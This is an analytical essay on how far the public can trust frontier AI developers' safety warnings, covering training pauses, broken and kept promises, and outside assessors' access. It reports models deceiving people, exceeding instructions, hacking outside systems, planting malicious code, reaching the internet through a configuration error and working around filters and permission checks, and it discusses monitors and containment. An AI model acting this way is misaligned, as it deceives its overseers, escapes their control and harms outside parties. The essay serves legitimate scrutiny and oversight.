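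Robinson was unusually well placed to judge whether those reports were fair. But a company with a broken culture can still publish an accurate report, and his complaint would be stronger evidence if he had named a test that OpenAI left out or a result that it misdescribed. OpenAI's reply also lacks specifics. An outsider who has only these two statements should trust the company's safety reports somewhat less, but can't tell which parts to doubt.

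### Models that staff don't want to release

The staff statements of September were mostly about the future, but in November Axios reported that people inside Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about models that already existed. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates.

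The sources described models that were far more capable than anything either company had released and were difficult, sometimes impossible, to contain or control even in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training more powerful models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models inside the companies or offer outsiders only narrower products.

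OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold models back. Neither reply contradicts the report's main point. Anthropic is right about internal use, because keeping a model from customers prevents them from misusing it but does nothing to stop it from escaping the company's own tests or tampering with its research. It also leaves only a few companies able to use an extremely powerful system.

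These accounts would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the companies have all their models under control, but easier to reconcile with a claim that the models they release are safe enough. If a company holds back a model that its staff consider too dangerous, its procedures have worked at least that far. A more troubling possibility is that customers hear only about the safer models, while the main danger comes from others.

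The timing also raises the question of whether Anthropic told investors enough. Its registration took effect on November 18, six days before the report. It had warned in the October filing that misbehaviour by models in internal use "could" result in models operating outside its intended controls. If that had already happened with its newest models, and was serious enough to matter to a reasonable investor, saying that it "could" happen might have been inadequate. But Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had hacked into outside organisations during tests, so investors knew that such things happened. A court would need to know what the newer models did, when they did it and who knew, which Mills' sources have not made public.

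### How much can insiders prove?

Staff are in a good position to know what people in their companies believe. They hear colleagues talk when no customer or reporter is present, and some have used unreleased models. The November report adds to earlier evidence from staff that developers' fear of their own systems is at least partly sincere.

Staff accounts are weaker evidence that the fear is correct. Axios admitted that the September warnings were vague and impossible to validate. A researcher who has watched a model escape from a sandbox knows something important about that model. But estimating the probability of extinction from there takes a long argument about future systems, and the researcher may be no better at making it than a well-informed outsider.

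It is also hard to tell how common the fear is. Suppose the two companies have 10,000 employees between them. If only 5% thought the best internal models were too dangerous to release, that would still be 500 people, and a reporter would need to find only about two dozen of them. The sources could therefore come from a large majority or a small minority. Some presumably described their colleagues' views as well as their own, which helps, but people tend to talk most with colleagues who agree with them.

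Public statements would also make staff seem more frightened than they are, because worried employees are more likely to speak up and be quoted. Employees who resign over safety write public letters, while those who think the risks are exaggerated keep working and have nothing newsworthy to say. Hubinger and Marks both lead safety teams, and people who choose that job are likely to be more worried than those who sell Claude. Reporters also prefer to quote people who fear catastrophe.

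Employees also face pressure to keep quiet about dangers. Those who own shares lose money if they scare away buyers, and those who want to stay in the industry have reason to be discreet. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may have made others more careful. Statements made despite these pressures deserve more weight than statements that benefit the speaker. Hubinger spoke under his own name while his employer was preparing to sell shares, so his statement is better evidence of sincere concern than an anonymous quotation.

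The numbers can also mislead, because colleagues influence one another. If 25 people each tested a model separately and came away alarmed, that would be powerful evidence, but if one person ran the test and told the other 24 about it, the evidence would be about as strong as a single report. Workplaces are usually somewhere in between, and when sources are anonymous, readers can't tell how many of them reached their views independently.

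An anonymous survey of all staff would avoid much of this trouble, especially if it had separate questions about released models, unreleased models and the next ten years. It would also show whether engineers and salespeople share the safety researchers' fears, and whether people who have used the strongest models worry more than those who have only heard about them.

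## Do developers' actions match their warnings?

Staff can describe what people inside a company fear, but the company loses little when they do. Sacrifices the company makes because of that fear are harder to fake.

### Why a costly action is better evidence

Economists call a message cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by sending it and the listener can't check it. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from such a message. If the speaker and the listener want nearly the same thing, the listener can learn quite a lot. As their interests diverge, the listener learns less, and past a certain point should ignore the message.

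Suppose the true danger is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and a company always wants the public to act as if it were 0.05 higher. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the public can then believe at most three messages: "low" (below about 0.13), "medium" (up to about 0.47) and "high" (above that). The company can't credibly give an exact figure, because the public knows it would exaggerate. "High" covers more than half the range, so the most alarming message is also the vaguest. If the company wants the public to act as if the danger were at least 0.25 higher, its messages convey no information. If it instead wanted to play the danger down, its most reassuring message would be the vaguest.

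In 1973, Michael Spence used the job market to describe how actions can be credible. Suppose a degree raises lifetime pay by $200,000, and getting one costs a capable person $100,000 in money and effort but a less capable person $250,000. Only capable people will get degrees, so employers can use degrees to identify them even if the degrees teach nothing. This is a costly signal, an action that is credible because an insincere party would be unlikely to take it.

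Shelving a model is evidence that a company believes its warning only if a company that doubted the warning would have released the model, even after counting what it would gain by shelving it. Suppose shelving a model would lose a company $300 million in sales, while releasing it could cause a disaster that would cost the company $50 billion. If the company puts the chance of disaster at 1%, shelving the model avoids an expected loss of $500 million, so it shelves the model. If it puts the chance at 0.1%, shelving avoids an expected loss of only $50 million, so it releases the model. But if shelving also brings in $260 million worth of goodwill, the total benefit to the doubting company is $310 million, and it shelves the model too.

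*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applied this idea to AI. It covers promises as well as sacrifices made up front. A promise can be credible if backing down would damage the political standing, reputation or finances of whoever made it.

In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic decided not to release an early version of Claude. This may have been the most expensive precaution any developer has taken, because OpenAI later won most of the consumer market. But Anthropic didn't know that a chatbot would become so popular, so the decision is evidence only that it would accept the loss it expected at the time.

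### The model that OpenAI shelved

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed a newspaper report that it had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and did more than people had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

OpenAI lost something by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, but it kept a good deal. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so it still had very new products to sell. Jackson (2026) reported in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI would build later versions on the same base model, which means it did not discard that training. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra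 in November.

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but Anthropic's revenue gives a sense of scale. Mowshowitz put it at $16.8 billion for the third quarter, or about $5.6 billion a month. A company of that size would lose about $250 million if it lost 3% of its sales for six weeks. The 3% is a guess, though Jackson found users promising to switch to Anthropic, and the news broke the day before OpenAI's developer conference.

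Jackson expected cynics to say that OpenAI had scrapped the launch to excite investors. He doubted it, partly because investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of safety problems. A more convincing commercial explanation is that a model that lies and exceeds its instructions is a bad product. OpenAI also had good reason to fear another scandal after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. A company that thought warnings of extinction were nonsense might have shelved the model for those reasons alone. The decision is decent evidence that OpenAI takes its alignment tests seriously, but weak evidence of what it expects from superintelligence.

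On the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It had created fake identities to deceive software developers and had planted malicious code. Jackson noted that the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had said were real. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called it "our most aligned model to date" in its account of the path to Astra. OpenAI did not withdraw the model. Doing so would have cost far more than holding back one that nobody had bought, and would have been much stronger evidence that OpenAI took its own warnings seriously.

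### Three pauses in training

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI did so again in the autumn.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until August 28 |
| Anthropic, after incidents reported in late July | Training of unreleased models | "Several weeks" |
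| OpenAI, from September 25 | Training of its latest models | About four weeks |

None of these pauses stopped all work. During the first one, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on its products, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" but gave no total. The only outside figure Forlini reported was experts' estimate that OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing power to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

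If OpenAI's pause left 100,000 chips idle for two weeks, and each would rent for $3 an hour, it would have wasted roughly $100 million. OpenAI could presumably have used many of them for something else, so the true figure might be much lower. Losing time to competitors would matter more, but OpenAI released Astra, one of the strongest models available, within a few weeks of the pause.

Critics can point to several reasons why a company might pause even if it didn't believe its own warnings. OpenAI had just attacked another business, and lawmakers were watching. It also needed to keep its researchers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026) that more of them would have left without a pause. The company had recently lost several senior safety staff, including its head of safety systems. If OpenAI paused to keep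 its researchers, the pause looks less selfless, but this explanation works only if the researchers take the danger seriously.

Helen Toner, who co-wrote *Decoding Intentions*, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign. She had voted to remove Altman while on OpenAI's board in 2023, so she had little reason to flatter him. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, also welcomed the pauses but asked the companies to act "proactively" next time. A pause before an incident would be better evidence, because it couldn't be an attempt to limit the scandal.

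OpenAI began its autumn pause two days after Altman promised the UN that the company would slow down unilaterally. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company had just disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on government websites over the summer. In September, one of its research models had also used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI kept Altman's promise, but it needed this second pause partly because the precautions it took during the first had not kept its research models off the internet.

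Anthropic's pause is more persuasive in one way, because a company that paused for publicity would probably have announced it sooner. In mid-August, Anthropic said publicly that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. It revealed only at the start of September that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The two statements may be consistent if Anthropic used the time to put those safeguards in place. However, Anthropic has not said exactly what it stopped, so nobody outside the company can estimate what the pause cost.

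### Safeguards that cost money every day

Some precautions cost money for as long as a company keeps them. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models during training and testing used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A company that didn't believe in the danger would be tempted to cut this cost quietly once attention had moved elsewhere, so the monitoring will be better evidence that OpenAI believes its warnings if the company is still paying for it in a few years.

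Anthropic said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April, before the summer's incidents. If each engineer costs the company $1 million a year, that is $150 million a year. Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, nearly 900 times as much. Better security also protects Anthropic's trade secrets, so the company would have spent some of this money anyway.

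It is harder to judge how much a developer gives up by restricting a release. OpenAI initially gave Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to only a small group of testers. It also warned ordinary customers that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Those interruptions make the product worse for paying customers, who want an agent to finish its work. But restricting the hacking abilities also reduces OpenAI's legal risk and can make them seem more valuable, as critics said of Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview.

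### Promises kept, changed and missed

The companies have a mixed record on their main safety promises.

| Promise | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018: stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI | OpenAI has not named a project that qualifies | Untested |
| OpenAI, July 2023: a fifth of its computing power for alignment | It disbanded the team within a year | Missed, according to staff |
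| OpenAI, 2023 and 2025: halt work on a model with Critical abilities until safeguards are ready | It paused or delayed parts of Astra's development | Largely kept |
| Anthropic, 2023: stronger safeguards for models that could help make weapons | It introduced them in May 2025 | Kept |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause training if safety measures fall behind | It withdrew the promise in February 2026 | Withdrawn |

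OpenAI made the promise about computing power when it set up its "superalignment" team, which was supposed to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date", which could be a much smaller share of the computing power it would have over those four years. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023 and tripled its annual supply each year. It would have 4,000 units over four years (100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700), and the team would get 20 units a year, or 80 in total, which is 2% of the supply.

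The team apparently didn't get even that. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power and that it never came close to its promised share. Jan Leike, who had jointly led the team, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups. That might be a sensible way to organise research, but it doesn't explain why the team lacked computing power while it existed. Keeping the promise would have been good evidence that OpenAI was worried about superintelligence, because a company that wasn't worried would be unlikely to give up scarce chips to study it. Failing to deliver the chips is evidence that OpenAI's leaders were less worried than they said, or that they were more worried about falling behind.

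OpenAI's safety framework changed more subtly. OpenAI wrote in the first version, from December 2023, that it would release only models whose risk was "medium" or below after safeguards, and would continue to develop only those at "high" or below. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI release a model with High or Critical abilities if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and adds the exception for a competitor's careless release. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the risk for everyone and limit what its own safeguards could achieve.

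This weakened the promise, but OpenAI didn't use the exception when it could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical. Instead, it slowed down and added safeguards. In August it announced that it would revise the framework again to cover more of the training process. The new version could well be stricter, but a company that rewrites its rules just as a model first reaches the top level should expect people to compare the two versions closely.

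### What Anthropic gave up in February

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, set out "AI Safety Levels", each with its own safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's statement that this system implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced this with the current split between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry.

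The 2026 revision completed a shift that was already under way, since the old promise had exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed for loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly enough to risk catastrophe. In 2024 it added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic gave three reasons for it. Tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they did little to persuade governments or competitors to act. American politics had turned against regulation. And one company might not be able to build the safeguards for the most capable models alone. Anthropic cited a study by the RAND research institute that found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security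 agencies. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic also mentioned "heightened competition".

These are reasonable grounds for changing a promise that the company might be unable to keep. Anthropic pointed out that it could instead have defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it would easily meet them. That would have been worse, because outsiders might not have noticed. But by Anthropic's own account, it had put the earlier safeguards in place "at reasonable costs", and it withdrew the promise before the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals carried on, had arisen.

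Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any developer's safety promises worthless. The second conclusion goes too far, since companies have kept some of their promises. But the episode does show that a company can back down with little penalty, which makes such promises a weak signal. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion nine months later, whatever it had lost in reputation.

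Anthropic stopped some training for several weeks that summer, even though it had already withdrawn its promise to do so. This was more cautious than its new policy required, but the public can't count on the company to make the same choice next time.

### Promises to slow down if others do

Both companies now say that they would slow down more if their competitors did. This is reasonable if most of the benefit comes from everyone slowing down together and a company that slows down alone would mainly fall behind. In that case, a sincere company should try to arrange an agreement to slow down together. There is some sign of such efforts. According to ABC News, OpenAI told reporters that it had talked to Anthropic and Google about pausing. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed their employees' letter on pacing.

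But a conditional promise costs nothing if the condition never comes true. Its expected cost to the company is:

*chance that the condition is met × chance that the company then has to keep its word × cost of keeping it*

Suppose a company promises to slow down if its competitors agree to do the same. Slowing down would cost it $10 billion, there is a 5% chance that its competitors will agree, and there is a 20% chance that anyone could hold the company to its promise. The promise then has an expected cost of $100 million. If the company considers an agreement impossible, the expected cost is zero. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so promises that depend on government action had an especially low expected cost that month.

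Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' caution depends on every competitor with a similar model, so one careless or secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from it. OpenAI weakened its 2018 promise to help a competitor by leaving the details to case-by-case agreements. Both companies also decide for themselves whether the conditions of their promises have been met.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". To make a conditional promise binding, a company would have to say in advance what its competitors must do, let someone else judge whether they had done it, and accept a penalty for breaking the promise. The penalty could come from a contract, a law or a deposit. If Anthropic deposited $5 billion that it would forfeit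 by breaking its promise, it would risk less than 4% of its cash, but far more than it risked with the promise it withdrew in February.

A company doesn't have to wait for all of this. It could slow down for a fixed period and extend the slowdown only if its competitors joined in, which would limit its losses and give them a reason to respond. Anthropic's new 14-day wait before it uses a frontier model for research is a small step of this kind, and it doesn't depend on what other companies do. If Anthropic trains such a model every three months, the wait takes up about 15% of the time between models, though research with older models can continue. OpenAI's first pause was a larger step. It stopped for two weeks while its main competitor said it had no need to, and it was still at the frontier in November. That is some evidence that a leading developer can stop alone for a few weeks without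 falling behind, but no company has tried stopping for a year.

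## How can outsiders check what developers claim?

Almost everything the public knows about the pauses of 2026 comes from the companies that paused. To check claims like these, outsiders need third-party assessment, in which a body that the developer does not run examines the developer's models or practices. In November 2026, one such assessment showed that Anthropic was less sure in private than in public about how much AI was speeding up its research. But the assessors had access only because Anthropic allowed it, and Anthropic decided how much of their evidence the public could see.

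### Different claims need different evidence

Claims about what a model can do are the easiest to check, because a tester can give the model a task and see whether it succeeds. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what testers should disclose about a test, including the exact system, its tools, the resources it had and the methods they used to bring out its abilities. These details matter most when a model fails, because it might have succeeded with better tools or more time.

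To check a safeguard, people have to try to defeat it. In 2025, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. But a safeguard that withstands every attack must also be switched on to be useful. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its automated filters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). The company then took a less favourable view of the past risk from known chemical and biological weapons. An assessor with access to operating records might have found the gap sooner.

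Outsiders need records and interviews to check claims about a company's conduct. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models over the previous six months. These reports are useful, but the framework is voluntary, and readers can't tell which cases OpenAI left out.

Who picks the records also matters. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 worked around filters and permission checks in fewer than 100 per million monitored completions. If an assessor examined 30,000 completions chosen at random and found no such behaviour, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 100 per million, because a higher rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A clean sample would show very little about the true rate if Anthropic chose the completions.

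Outsiders can check forecasts only later, and only if they include a date and a probability. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gave a 70% chance to an event that never happened scores 0.49, and someone who gave it 10% scores 0.01. A single forecast proves little, but a few dozen would show whose judgement to trust. No one will ever score a forecast of extinction, but developers could forecast nearer events, such as how many serious incidents they will report next year.

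| Claim | Evidence needed | Who can see it now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model can or can't do something dangerous | Tests with safeguards off and enough time and computing power | The developer, government institutes and invited testers | Routine access to models that only the company's staff use |
| Safeguards would prevent harm | Attempts to defeat them, and records showing that they were on | Anyone can attack a public product; invited testers can attack internal monitors | Records that the assessor selects |
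| The company follows its own rules | Internal records and private interviews | Staff, the board and assessors whom the company admits | Interviews that don't need the company's permission |
| AI is speeding up AI research | Internal test scores, computing power, staffing and surveys | The developer, and METR for eleven weeks at Anthropic | Evidence the public can read, and similar data from other companies |
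| Something will happen by a certain date | A probability, a deadline and a rule for judging the outcome | Everyone, once the company publishes them | Enough forecasts of this kind to score |

Until recently, outside testers usually saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. A model may do its worst damage while only the company's own staff are using it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and nobody can learn those by questioning the model. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, hopes to work as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the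 conclusion. The argument still seems right, since both OpenAI's and Anthropic's hacking incidents happened before any customer was involved.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has the longest public record of checking Anthropic's arguments about risk. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR said at the time that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

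In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, which had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought Anthropic had not adequately supported it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and its framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but later evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

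A company that reaches a correct conclusion through a bad argument may reuse that argument and be wrong next time. An outsider who only tested Opus 4.6 would have confirmed Anthropic's conclusion but missed the weakness in its reasoning.

METR then looked directly at how fast Anthropic was progressing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, or roughly half a year of one person's work. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. This was a substantial effort for an outside review, but small compared with the size of the company.

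METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to such tests than its competitors' models.

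*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of it, and saw no obvious bottleneck to research accelerating further over the next year. These findings make a real speed-up likely, but the tests mostly have clear right answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

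METR could publish its main conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This is a good reason on safety grounds, because publishing a faster way to build AI would speed up the race between developers, but a company protecting its trade secrets would say the same thing. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its conclusions depended on that material, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what was withheld, but have to trust METR about what it contains.

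Redactions were much less of a problem earlier in the year, when METR studied the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from redactions noted in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Evidence about faster research is probably harder to publish because it is worth more to competitors, but the public needs it to judge claims about recursive self-improvement.

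### One estimate in two versions

METR's comparison of the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report showed why access matters. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2", the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what Anthropic wrote in the private version of the report. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed 2. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

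Anthropic's public statement matched its best guess, so it was not a lie. But it left out the uncertainty, which was the most important part because the estimate was so close to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

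### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic. Altman later promised the same at OpenAI. On November 16, OpenAI announced pilot agreements with Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
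|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Sets its own priorities within that run; expects to test OpenAI's monitors again |
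| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no payment |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the rules. Transluce's staff can read models' raw chains of thought, selected internal tests and many records of past training. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also had to approve each person, which let it screen for security problems and conflicts of interest. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually limit how soon assessors can take a job with the company they assessed.

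Transluce controls its report's conclusions, but OpenAI can see the report early and ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction because the models that reportedly frightened staff in November were unreleased. The board committee, which has authority over the company, will get the complete findings, but the public won't learn from Transluce whether the staff's fears are justified.

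Apollo Research has a different restriction. Its staff can't publish something they learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, they can report the refusal and explain how it limits their conclusions. The rule sensibly guards against publishing an employee's mistake, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it.

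These terms are better than some earlier ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from contracts that treated an assessor's own work and the contract's terms as confidential, and required OpenAI's written approval for publications. In 2026, assessors can at least tell the public what they asked for and didn't get. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right as an essential part of its agreement.

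The pilot still falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

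By December 4, Apollo Research was publicly complaining about limits on its access. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo warned that it might be unable to determine whether the models could act against users. Apollo would have found it much harder to make this complaint under the 2025 contracts, so the right to describe such limits has already proved useful.

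In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and thought some access was much better than none, especially as nobody had forced OpenAI to give it, but he concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. He thought Goodfire's role resembled contract work, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which is a good sign of its independence, but it is uncomfortable for an assessor to criticise a company that might one day buy it.

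*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants assessors to give companies time to fix findings before publishing them. This is standard practice for security flaws, because criminals could exploit a flaw that hasn't been fixed. It makes less sense for findings about a company's conduct. A company can't undo a past breach of its own rules, so a delay only postpones the bad news.

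### Government testers and outside grades

The UK's AISI and the American CAISI don't need AI companies' money, and their staff can work with secret information about weapons and cyberattacks. AISI's tests provided the best independent evidence that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models can break into company networks. OpenAI says both institutes have helped improve its safeguards.

But both test models by agreement with the developers and have no general power to require access. A company that disliked a result could offer less access next time. No company appears to have done this to AISI, which has published many unflattering results. Still, a tester might soften its findings to avoid that risk. The institutes also depend on politicians for their budgets and priorities, and CAISI works for a president who calls the danger of an AI takeover a hoax.

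The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade developers' safety practices, using public documents and a questionnaire that companies can choose to answer. Its December 2025 *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and five other companies a D or D−. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

These grades help readers compare what companies disclose. They also put some pressure on companies to disclose more, because a journalist can understand a letter grade much faster than a 186-page risk report. But a panel that reads only public documents can't tell whether a company follows its policy, so a developer that publishes an excellent policy and follows it poorly could get a better grade than a careful one that publishes little. Companies can also question the institute's neutrality because it campaigns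 for stricter limits on AI, although the experts assign the grades.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, turned some voluntary disclosures into legal duties. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. It has to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also has to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet these requirements and comparable European ones.

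SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a company is following its framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's statement "not yet by a factor of 2" shows how difficult such cases could be. Prosecutors could argue that the statement misled readers by leaving out the uncertainty, but Anthropic could answer that it had published its honest best guess, and it would probably win.

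The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. At its revenue for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes. Developers probably fear bad publicity and shareholder lawsuits more.

New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office to oversee them. It allows penalties for violations, including false statements, of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. Neither state requires developers to give outside assessors access.

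The European Union has the strongest powers. Under the AI Act, its AI Office can demand documents and access to a model, which it can evaluate itself or through independent experts it appoints. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information in response to a request. At Anthropic's recent revenue, 3% would be roughly $2 billion. Signatories to the accompanying code of practice commit to independent outside evaluation of their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. Developers can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but they still have to obey the Act.

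The AI Office gained the power to fine developers only four months ago, so it is too early to know how willing it is to use that power.

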